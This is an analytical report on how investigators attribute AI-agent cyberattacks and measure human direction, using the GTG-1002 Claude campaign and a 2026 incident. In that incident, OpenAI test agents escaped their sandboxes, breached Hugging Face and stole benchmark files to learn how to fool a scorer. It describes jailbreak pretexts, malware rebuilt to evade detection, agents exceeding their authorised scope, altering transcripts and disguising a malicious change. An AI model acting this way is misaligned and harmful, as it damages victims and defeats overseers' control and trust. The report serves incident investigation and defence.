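The timing of messages can help show whether anyone was watching. If a human writes unprompted within a minute of a surprising result, they were probably following the work. If an agent spends hours on an obvious mistake and nobody corrects it, probably nobody was watching, or the person watching couldn't recognise the mistake.

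Working hours are another clue. Klein said that GTG-1002 was active only during the Chinese working day and took a regular lunch break. Claude worked for hours at a stretch, so an operator who didn't have to be present could have started a run before going home. The activity stopped when the people did, which suggests that they wanted to be there or that the agents soon needed them.

Where such clues are absent, the honest entry is "no recorded intervention", and the count is a minimum.

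### Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002

The best-known figure for AI autonomy in a real intrusion comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic believes a Chinese state sponsor backed the human operators, who began by specifying a target. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their custom framework split each attack into small tasks for several instances of Claude, tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. According to VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon*, the operators breached four of their roughly thirty targets.

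Claude needed a human's permission to go from reconnaissance to active exploitation, and again to use stolen credentials to move through the network. Humans also made the final decision about which data to take and keep. Anthropic's shorter announcement, published under the same title, puts the total at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Campaign" presumably means the attack on a single target, since picking thirty targets one by one would already take more than six decisions. Across all thirty targets, that would make 120 to 180 decisions if every attack had run its full course, and fewer in practice because most failed.

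Anthropic published timings for two examples. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit, breaking in and exploring the network, and a human spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. In the second, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a human spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review.

For the first example, the lowest and highest possible human shares of the time are:

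2 / (2 + 240) ≈ 0.8 per cent

10 / (10 + 60) ≈ 14 per cent

Each extreme pairs a short review with a long run, or a long review with a short run. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long runs, the human share was only 3 to 4 per cent. The second example gives 1 to 14 per cent, or 4 to 5 per cent if short reviews again went with short runs and long with long. Anthropic estimates that humans contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort, so its figure probably includes work besides these reviews, or uses a unit other than time.

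The human decided to exploit the target, but Claude had apparently tested its exploit against the target's systems before it asked for approval. In the database example, it had created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results to a "local system" before the human approved what to take. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's systems when the human gave permission to remove it.

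Anthropic bases the 80 to 90 per cent figure on the campaign's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It also says Claude took in far more data than it wrote, and regards this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for humans. But an AI summarising a large database for a human also takes in a lot and writes little, and Claude was producing such summaries for the approvals.

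It isn't clear what total the percentage refers to. Anthropic's full report applies it to "tactical operations" and "tactical work", while the announcement applies it to the whole campaign. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* restates it as a share of technical steps. If the total is tactical work, it excludes choosing targets and building the framework, which humans did.

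Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it would have missed some of the human work. Claude sometimes invented results or claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check what it reported, and they may have used other tools to do so. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions succeeded, and the estimate doesn't include the hours those teams worked.

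### The withdrawn request rate

Anthropic's announcement of 13 November 2025 originally said the AI had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Two months later, Technology Magazine was still printing the original figure.

The correction changes the figure from a rate to a total. At three requests a second, 3,000 requests take about 17 minutes, while a rate of 3,000 a second would produce about three million in that time. The corrected peak is still too fast for a person to write each request, but ordinary scanning software easily exceeds it.

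The speed of the attack can't show how many of the choices came from Claude and how many from fixed rules in the attackers' framework, which handled the transitions between phases. Anthropic's full report nevertheless treats that speed as proof that the model was acting autonomously rather than as an interactive assistant. Anthropic could work out how many choices came from each source using the prompts and replies, but it has published neither the logs nor counts from them.

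### One operation, several scores

The published figures are enough to score a GTG-1002 attack in different ways. We use a target where the attack ran its full course, with five human decision points. Anthropic doesn't say how many actions a single target involved, so we assume 3,000. We get the total time by adding the times in the two published examples.

| What the investigator counts | Human | AI | Human share |
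|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5 | 3,000 | 0.2% |
| Time | 7 to 30 minutes | 3 to 10 hours | 1 to 14% |
| Consequential decisions | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Decisions reserved for humans | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The four human decisions are which target to attack, whether to go ahead with exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to remove. The five AI decisions are which flaw to attack, which credentials to try where, which internal systems to search, whether to create the hidden account and which data looked valuable. Another investigator could split or merge these decisions and get 30 or 60 per cent.

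The operation looks almost entirely autonomous in the first row and entirely under human control in the last. Both figures are correct but not very informative. The number of actions depends heavily on how the agent works, since one scan can generate hundreds of requests and one approval can authorise all of them. The last row is necessarily 100 per cent because it counts only the decisions that the operators kept for themselves.

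The third row comes closest to what people usually mean by being in charge, but investigators need to define "consequential" before they read the log. They could call a decision consequential if a different choice would have changed who was attacked, whether the intruder got in, or what the victim lost. They should then publish the list of these decisions and who made each one, so that readers who disagree about an item can recalculate the share.

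A fifth option is to estimate how much human labour the AI replaced, which requires a baseline for how long people would have taken. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's report for a baseline of 10 to 15 skilled operators in a traditional campaign, but the published report contains no such figure.

### What outside researchers objected to

A security specialist who writes as djnn complained that Anthropic had left out the usual contents of a threat report, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, fingerprints of their files and the names of their tools. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes djnn's conclusion that little of the information was verifiable. The objection is fair, because other organisations could have searched their own logs for the addresses and perhaps confirmed parts of the campaign. They still couldn't have confirmed the 80 to 90 per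 cent figure, because the approvals left no record on the victims' systems.

djnn also missed a mapping to the standard catalogue of techniques. The MITRE ATT&CK entry on the campaign has since supplied one, but its description follows Anthropic's closely and adds little independent confirmation.

On the security blog mbgsec (2025), the author asked how Anthropic had arrived at its percentages, and whether it had counted lines of code or weighed the importance of the work. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic's publications on the campaign include neither the explanation nor the logs. The mbgsec author suspected that Anthropic was trying not to give other attackers a blueprint. That is a good reason to withhold exploits and prompts, but Anthropic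 could publish a table of human messages by type and target, with the number of tool calls between them, without helping attackers.

The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one from the security firm Volexity, which included technical indicators and warned that no single data point can prove that an attacker used a language model. Volexity based its conclusion on the attackers' nonsensical decisions, fast tempo and varied campaigns taken together. It claimed only that the group used language models to assist its operations, which requires less evidence than Anthropic's claim.

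Other researchers thought the AI had added little. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports comparisons with Metasploit and SEToolkit, two long-established hacking toolkits, and quotes the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont saying that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. The comparison helps in judging how dangerous the campaign was, but not in judging who chose the steps. A person using Metasploit normally decides which of its ready-made exploits to use and what to do next, whereas Claude made many of those choices in this campaign.

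The low success rate is similarly limited as evidence about autonomy, because an AI can fail autonomously. SC Media puts the rate at roughly 10 to 17 per cent, and VentureBeat's four out of thirty would be 13 per cent. With so few successes, Anthropic's account of the later approvals, for stolen credentials and data, rests on only a handful of intrusions.

Tentler also doubted that attackers could get a model to comply 90 per cent of the time when everyone else has to deal with refusals. The best evidence that they can comes from OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which describes an attacker who ran Claude Code and Codex on someone else's server and met only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. The researchers report running into several policy violations themselves while using Claude to build a tool for reading his logs. Tentler's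 complaint about refusals was therefore reasonable, but not a good reason to doubt the campaign.

### An operator who edits the workflow

The clearest example of a human controlling agents without conversing with them is GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operator. The operator mostly stepped in to edit the agents' written workflows, which were Claude Code skills, instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. The agents researched and registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the operator's plans and attacks, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

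Other agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware. When a product had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected, then prepared it for use. A log of one such cycle might contain no human messages, even though a human had set the goal and the stopping condition.

If an operator changes one line in an agent's skill file and the agent then sends 500 emails under the new wording, a count of messages would show one human intervention, or none if the edit happened outside the conversation, even though the edit shaped all 500 emails. If investigators have the old versions of the file, they can code each version as a dated instruction and link it to every action the agent took while it was in use.

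Anthropic's remark that the human mainly edited skills comes at the end of its account of the phishing, and may apply only to the phishing. During the intrusions, the AI ran commands on victims' machines, collected credentials and moved through networks "under the actor's direction". It would be a mistake to assume from the remark that the whole operation was so lightly supervised. Anthropic gives no percentage, timings or number of decision points for GTG-20006, so readers can't tell from its report whether this group left more to the AI than GTG-1002 did.

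### A novice with more than 1,000 sessions

The attacker in the OALABS case, whose vague orders led to breaches of at least 14 companies, appears to have been a beginner. According to the researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, he seemed to lack much of the technical skill that the agent supplied. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5, with a little help from OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. He told the models he was running authorised security tests, and reworded his request when one of them refused.

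flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster* describes the breaches as happening "on autopilot". The number of sessions suggests otherwise. A session normally starts with a prompt, so unless software launched some of them, the attacker typed at least 1,000 messages, or about 70 for every company breached. (Some of those sessions would have gone on failed targets or on other work.) GTG-1002's operators would have made at most 180 of Anthropic's critical decisions. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since a message needn't be a critical decision, but the beginner may well have intervened more often than the state-backed professionals.

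He also seems to have followed the work closely. flyingpenguin notes that the activity matched business hours in Addis Ababa, where the researchers believe he lives. Before Claude wrote one report, he asked it whether an attacker had a chance of "getting a shell", meaning control of the machine's command line. That question, short and misspelled in the original, pushed the agent from surveying a system towards breaking into it.

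The case also shows why investigators have to check who wrote each message. The attacker had copied Claude from a software developer's server, which someone compromised on 2 February 2026, and the developer's own sessions came with it. OALABS had to put the sessions in chronological order to see that two people had used the same copy. If investigators had relied on an automatic count of human messages, they would have attributed months of the developer's instructions about website design to the attacker.

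### Does a detailed prompt mean more control?

The recovered prompts don't support treating a request like "recon this" as a sign that the AI was in charge, or a page of precise instructions as a sign that the human was. According to VentureBeat, GTG-1002's technical queries were five to ten words long, though its framework may have written some of them.

An operator with expertise in one area can also write very short prompts in another. Cisco Talos describes the operator of a bulk-email platform who gave the AI orders as brief as "u do it". He knew little about programming but a great deal about email. He supplied several of the ideas behind the platform's design, noticed when its delivery statistics were implausible, and made the AI find its own mistakes.

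Long prompts can contain very little direction. The operator in the CloudSEK case reused a template about authorised testing whose only purpose was to get past the models' safeguards. HEAL Security reports that the novice added personas, such as an experienced penetration tester, and often used AI-written engagement documents. An investigator who measured control by word count would credit him with instructions he hadn't written.

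The codes separate skill from direction better than length does. The main signs of skill are technical help and corrections that turn out to be right, while choosing targets, giving instructions and giving approvals are signs of direction. On the published evidence, the novice would score low on skill because he depended on Claude for the method, and high on direction because he picked the victims and kept asking for more access.

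Investigators could test how much a human's message mattered by replaying the log. They would load the conversation up to that point into the same model and harness, leave the message out, and let the agent continue against an isolated copy of the target. They would need to repeat this perhaps 20 times because a model's output varies between runs. The human had added little if the agent took the same next step as in the log in 18 of the 20 runs, but the message probably changed the course of the intrusion if the agent did so in only one.

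Replay works only while the provider still offers the same model version, and only if investigators can reproduce the target's responses. It is most useful for corrections and vague instructions given partway through an attack. An opening message such as "recon this" needs no replay, because without it Claude would have had no target.

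## What outside investigators got right and wrong in the Hugging Face intrusion

Investigators seldom find out whether they interpreted an intrusion correctly. The Hugging Face case is an exception, because the company whose agents carried out the intrusion came forward five days after Hugging Face published its first account.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a target program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied their software packages. They then obtained Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and uploaded datasets built to make Hugging Face's servers run their commands. By OpenAI's account, they ran code on 41 of those servers and downloaded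 four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 of their actions, dated 9 to 13 July.

### Three accounts in six weeks

Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, before it knew who was behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the attackers. On 26 August, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR researchers published what they had found in six days on OpenAI's premises.

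| Question | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | METR and Redwood, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human? | An autonomous AI agent system | OpenAI's models | OpenAI's models |
| Which model? | Unknown, either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model | About 95% of agents ran on the unreleased model, 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many agents? | A "swarm", with no count | No count | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack |
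| Motive? | None given | Stealing test solutions | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |
| Human direction? | None, since the system was autonomous "end to end" | None, since the attack was an unintended result of a test | The tasks didn't authorise it, and agents gave one another orders |

Hugging Face's answers in the first and last rows have held up. It had much better evidence for the first than for the last.

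### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face concluded that an agent framework had run the campaign, and that it appeared to be built on a harness for security research. That was close to the truth, since the agents were taking a hacking test. But the company didn't list the traces that had convinced it, so readers on 16 July couldn't check the conclusion. It did mention many thousands of actions, short-lived sandboxes and control channels that moved between public services, all of which a well-funded human group could produce with scripts.

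Some of Hugging Face's best evidence came from logs it recovered from the external system the agents worked from, apparently a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. According to Greenblatt and his colleagues, the agents used it partly because Hugging Face had rejected some of their requests as bot traffic for coming straight from an OpenAI server. Routing the attack through Modal made it harder to trace to OpenAI, but also left a record of the agents' commands that Hugging Face could recover.

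The total of 17,613 actions therefore includes some that the agents took elsewhere. According to noze's daily figures, 4,914 of them, or 28 per cent, date from 9 and 10 July. The METR and Redwood investigators put the first confirmed reading of a file on a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July. An investigator who assumed that every action took place inside Hugging Face would have dated the break-in two days too early.

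Hugging Face couldn't identify the model. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. Hugging Face had considered a jailbroken hosted model (one tricked into ignoring its safety rules) and an unrestricted open-weight model, but neither was correct. A fingerprinting tool trained on public models wouldn't have helped much, because it would have had no samples of the research model.

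Both possibilities also implied that somebody had chosen a model to attack with. This was a reasonable guess, because earlier AI intrusions such as GTG-1002 had human operators. Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented it on 20 July as part of a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. No criminal was behind this intrusion, so an investigator who relied on past cases would have been looking for the wrong kind of source.

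Hugging Face's best clue to what was behind the intrusion was probably the choice of files. OpenAI describes agents taking a 16 MB private archive and a 731 MB private file, both from CyberGym, another benchmark of hacking skill. Most thieves with that much control over a company's servers would look for something to sell. An intruder who takes benchmark files is more likely to be interested in a test, and may be an AI that is being tested.

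Hugging Face couldn't count the agents either. Its later technical summary, as quoted by Schneier on Security, still refers to "the agent". The hundreds of agents were hard to tell apart because they shared stolen credentials on their message board and worked through the same outside machine. They also controlled Hugging Face's servers through a script that fetched new commands every five seconds from a single public dataset, and the script would have behaved the same way however many agents had written the commands.

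### How the two companies found the match

OpenAI had the records Hugging Face lacked, but at first it didn't know they mattered. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's own network. Responders traced some of it to an outside storage account, found Hugging Face credentials among the files, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. OpenAI learned from this investigation that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

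The matching credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence of a connection, because users had left some credentials exposed on the internet and two unrelated intruders could have found the same ones. But Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. All three matches are hard to explain unless both companies were looking at the same agents.

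Hugging Face therefore had OpenAI's hostname in its evidence by 20 July, though it isn't clear when the company noticed it. A hostname wouldn't have justified an accusation, because intruders often work from hijacked machines and OpenAI could have been another victim.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to recognise the behaviour. On 27 June, its responders linked a scan of the internal network to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Agents overloaded the server on 4 July, OpenAI replaced it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The developer's records can establish who was behind an intrusion, but only if someone suspects the developer and checks them.

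### How many agents took part

The figure of 700 comes from an AI classifier that Greenblatt and his colleagues ran over about 1,300 transcripts. It counted any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Some of the 700 may have taken part only briefly, so a stricter definition would give a smaller number, though still a very large one. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

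Even with inside access, the investigators started with incomplete records. On their first two visits, they had only OpenAI's first, smaller set of transcripts, which they suspected covered a minority of the attack. They took 15 messages about Hugging Face and could trace only three to transcripts in the set. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the activity. OpenAI supplied the fuller set for a third visit, during which the investigators also discovered that agents had altered parts of some transcripts. A report published after the second visit would have missed most of what happened, even though it drew on genuine OpenAI logs.

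Even the inside accounts differ on some details. The METR and Redwood report says one agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says an agent found 14 that day. Both may be true if only some of the 14 worked at first, but neither report explains the difference.

### What the agents wanted

On 21 July OpenAI wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken in to get test solutions. Hugging Face's technical report a week later also described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat. As Fortune (2026) noted, OpenAI contributed to that report, so it wasn't independent confirmation.

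Greenblatt and his colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but they think most wanted to find out how they would be scored, rather than to get the answers. Many of the agents on the message board had impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw couldn't be used to get the flag. Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the right string. But they had read the paper on the benchmark and believed a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They hoped Hugging Face's files would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

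They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts this way, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags they had worked out.

No victim could have inferred that motive from its own systems. Stealing a benchmark file leaves the same evidence whether the thief wants the answers or the marking scheme, and nothing at Hugging Face could have shown that the agents were worried about a check that didn't exist.

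The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. With so much overlap, the ranking depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. The investigators didn't check the classifications in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The sample also leaves out the agents that had started the attack before that hour.

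OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions, but one of its figures better fits the explanation that they were looking for ways to fool the scorer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An agent that believes its task is impossible has much more reason to find out how to fool the scorer than to steal a solution.

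### Whether a human gave the order

Hugging Face correctly called the intrusion autonomous, but it couldn't have known this at the time because it had many of the agents' commands but not their prompts. If a criminal had told the agents to break into Hugging Face and then left them alone, the commands could have looked much the same.

An outsider who could see only how the agents divided their labour would have had good reason to suspect that a person was assigning the work. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments to others and accounted for about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents coordinated the attack itself, and many specialised in one part of it. The agents also had rules for putting work on hold and vetoing a plan.

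Investigators can prove that a human gave an order by finding one message, but to show that nobody did, they need to check every way an order could have reached the agents. Here, those were the original prompts, any later messages to the agents, and the message board. Only OpenAI had records of all three.

Greenblatt and his colleagues found that all or nearly all the agents had started with ExploitGym tasks, which told them to use only the specified flaw. The agents' reasoning also shows they knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another considered the attack out of scope but went ahead because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

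It is harder to rule out human involvement through the message board, because anyone who could write to it could use any name, so a human could in theory have posed as an agent. (The agents started signing important messages on 13 July to guard against impersonation.) The investigators tested 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely agent. One remained unexplained, so up to about 5 per cent of all messages could have had some other source, at 95 per cent confidence. But the investigators could also follow the decisive steps in the transcripts and read the reasoning of the two agents that took them. One agent discovered the credentials and was the first to read files on a Hugging Face server, and the other was the first to run code there.

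It is very unlikely that a human ordered the intrusion, although the evidence has gaps. The investigators list twelve AI searches of the full set of transcripts, and none of them looked for orders from a human. OpenAI also chose the period they studied and retrieved the records for them, and an accident is less damaging to OpenAI than an order would have been. But to hide an order, the company would have had to remove it without leaving contradictions in more than a thousand long transcripts that refer to one another's messages.

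At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know which one. If a person did this, it was a human intervention that stopped the agents but didn't direct them. Hugging Face would have seen only a drop in activity, which could easily have looked like a human team stopping for the night.

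People at OpenAI made choices that contributed to the attack. They launched the tests, turned off safeguards and let testing resume after the trouble in early July. They had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded it for bypassing restrictions. All this belongs in an account of human responsibility, but none of this was an instruction to attack Hugging Face.

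### When the analyst is one of the suspects

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Greenblatt and the other METR and Redwood investigators could read only selected parts themselves. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents they were studying. They didn't catch the model lying, but they say it could have lied without their noticing.

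The mistakes they did catch were more ordinary. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Once, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the seriousness of the behaviour, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

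This bias matters most for questions about motive and authority. An AI analyst that accepts another agent's approval as permission could also accept an agent's account of why it acted. The bias is less likely to distort the count of agents, because that depends on what they did. The investigators expect some errors remain and are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

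Hugging Face faced the same problem of scale and first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. GLM-5.2 had no part in the attack, so its analysis avoided the conflict of interest, but it could still have made the same ordinary mistakes.

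### What public records can show

Outside investigators can also start without the victim's logs or the developer's help. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rogue Agents Investigation* what their firm, Asymmetric Security, found in 48 hours using only public data. The firm was following up reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026.

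Outside investigators had a surprising amount of evidence, because the agents had used public web services to get round the limits of their sandbox. One of these services opens web pages for users and publishes a report of what it found. The agents could read their results in these reports, which were open to anyone. Some reports preserved the agents' code, including a program that fetched a spreadsheet of prescription figures and calculated averages. Web archives had kept other requests the agents had made.

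Majid and colleagues established from these records that agents had reached a pre-production (test) site belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They saw similar activity against test sites at three other organisations. Some of the requests returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know. The agents had also looked for exposed configuration files on one research site and tried to make a US Department of Education database return more records than it should. The investigators confirmed these attempts but found no evidence that they worked.

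The motive was easier to infer than in the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents were searching for health, trade and university statistics, which suggests someone had given them research tasks, possibly as part of an evaluation. In a wiki message from 21 June, an agent asked for exact prescription figures and ways to retrieve them. An administrator later deleted the message, but a copy survived on another site.

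Other records didn't survive or weren't accessible, so Majid and colleagues couldn't rule out that agents had reached sensitive data. The surviving reports are also a biased sample, because they come from services that publish what their users do. An agent that used a more private service would have left nothing for an outsider to find. The targets' own logs could supply some of the missing evidence, although they might show only the go-between's address.

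The investigation is weaker evidence of whose agents these were, because it started from reports that they were OpenAI's. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack gives the link some support, since it describes agents using public web services as go-betweens in much the same way. An imitator could have learned the method from that account once it came out in late August, so records dated before then would be better evidence.

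Public data also can't show how much of the intrusion a human directed. Majid and colleagues inferred a research task from the agents' searches, but whoever set it could have told the agents to get the figures only from public sources or by any means. The agents' requests might look the same either way, and the prompts are in the developer's records.

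## Combining the signs into an estimate that allows for deception

OpenAI's records settled most of the questions about the Hugging Face intrusion. Investigators without such records have to combine several weaker signs, some of which the intruder may have planted. Forensic scientists combine weak signs such as fibres, glass and shoe prints, and their method works for log entries too.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

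Investigators start with the prior odds, which are the odds of one explanation against another before they consider the evidence. They multiply these by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds. This is Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator thinks an unsupervised agent is a third as likely as a supervised one, then finds evidence that is five times as probable if the agent was unsupervised than if it was supervised. The odds that the agent was unsupervised become 5 to 3, a probability of about 63 per cent.

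The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had reported an end-to-end AI attack as of February 2026. The investigator might then have started at odds of 1 to 30, and the same evidence would have given a probability of only 14 per cent. Odds of 1 to 3 are easier to defend now that there are known cases.

Forensic practitioners therefore normally report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan to standardise this approach across nearly sixty laboratories. Guidance for England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), warns against the transposed conditional, which here would mean concluding that an intruder working at machine speed is nearly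 always an AI agent because AI agents nearly always work at machine speed.

The same guidance separates questions about where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether they committed an offence, and leaves the last to the court. In an intrusion, these correspond roughly to which model wrote the commands, who chose the steps, and who is legally responsible.

### An invented case

Suppose investigators consider four explanations. They call an agent supervised if a human gave it at least one order, correction or refusal after the start. The numbers below are invented. The last three columns show the probability of finding each piece of evidence under each explanation, given the earlier evidence.

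| Explanation | Starting probability | Machine speed | Fast repairs that fit the errors | Agent log with human orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human typing | 20% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Human with scripts | 40% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Supervised agent | 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Unsupervised agent | 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

With more than two explanations, investigators multiply the starting probability of each by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. They then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent. A human with scripts has a starting probability of 0.4, and the probability of the evidence under that explanation is 0.8, so the product is 0.32. The products for all four explanations add up to 0.652, so the new probability of a human with scripts is 0.32 ÷ 0.652, or about 49 per cent.

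| Explanation | Start | After speed | After repairs | If the log has human orders | If the log has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human typing | 20% | 0.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Human with scripts | 40% | 49% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Supervised agent | 30% | 37% | 70% | 99.5% | 35% |
| Unsupervised agent | 10% | 14% | 26% | 0.5% | 65% |

Machine speed almost rules out manual typing but barely changes the odds among the other three explanations. The repairs make scripts unlikely, but a supervised agent is still 2.7 times as likely as an unsupervised one.

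Only the log distinguishes a supervised agent from an unsupervised one. Human orders are 80 times as likely to appear in the log if the agent was supervised. Their absence is weaker evidence that it was unsupervised, being only about five times as probable in that case (0.99 against 0.2), because an operator can give orders where the log doesn't record them.

The 65 per cent covers two possibilities: a criminal launched the agent and left it alone, or nobody told the agent to attack. To separate them, investigators would have to split the last row in two and look at the agent's original instructions.

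### Counting the same thing twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is only valid if each new piece of evidence adds something that the earlier pieces don't already explain. Suppose an intruder sends two requests a second for 24 hours. The high speed, the 172,800 requests and the round-the-clock activity are not three independent signs of an AI agent, because the number of requests is just the speed multiplied by the time, and unattended software would explain both the speed and the hours.

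If an investigator gives each of the three signs a ratio of 3 in favour of an agent over a script, multiplying them gives 27, which turns even odds into a 96 per cent probability that an agent ran the intrusion. A single ratio of 3 for all three signs together gives 75 per cent. Even that is too high, because scripts are just as fast and can also run around the clock. The Forensic Science Regulator calls the error of multiplying ratios for overlapping signs "double-counting" and warns that people without expertise in the evidence may not notice it.

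For two pieces of evidence, A and B, the correct calculation under an explanation H is:

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A and H)

The last term, the probability of B once A is known, is often hard to estimate. A practical alternative is to group the signs by what causes them and give each group one ratio. Speed, volume and hours form the first group, comments, language and invented names the second, repairs and changes of plan the third, and records of human orders the fourth. The groups aren't fully independent either, because one person trying to mislead investigators could fake signs in all of them.

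### Olympic Destroyer

State hackers have done this. On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. Within days, research teams had found features in it they associated with groups in China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*.

Several clues pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Talos, Cisco's threat research team, noted that the malware looked for a file with a name like those Lazarus had used, and erased large files in the same unusual way as Lazarus's malware. Both details were already public, so anyone could have copied them. Talos also discussed a finding that 18.5 per cent of the code matched a tool used by a Chinese group, but that tool was based on a program anyone could download.

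The best clue was the program's hidden header, which lists the tools used to build it. Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, reported that the header was identical to one in Lazarus malware. But the header listed Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft toolkit, while the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces, so someone had copied the header from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found a version of the malware with a genuine header, apparently built after the attack by someone too rushed to fake it.

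In October 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*). No court has tested the charges. According to Alston Privacy, the indictment describes the malware's resemblance to Lazarus code as deliberate.

The case shows how much the possibility of forgery weakens a strong clue. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of finding this header if Lazarus built the malware, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a match by accident if someone else did. Now add a 5 per cent chance that someone else would copy the header on purpose. The likelihood ratio falls from 900 to about 18:

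0.9 / 0.001 = 900

0.9 / (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 18

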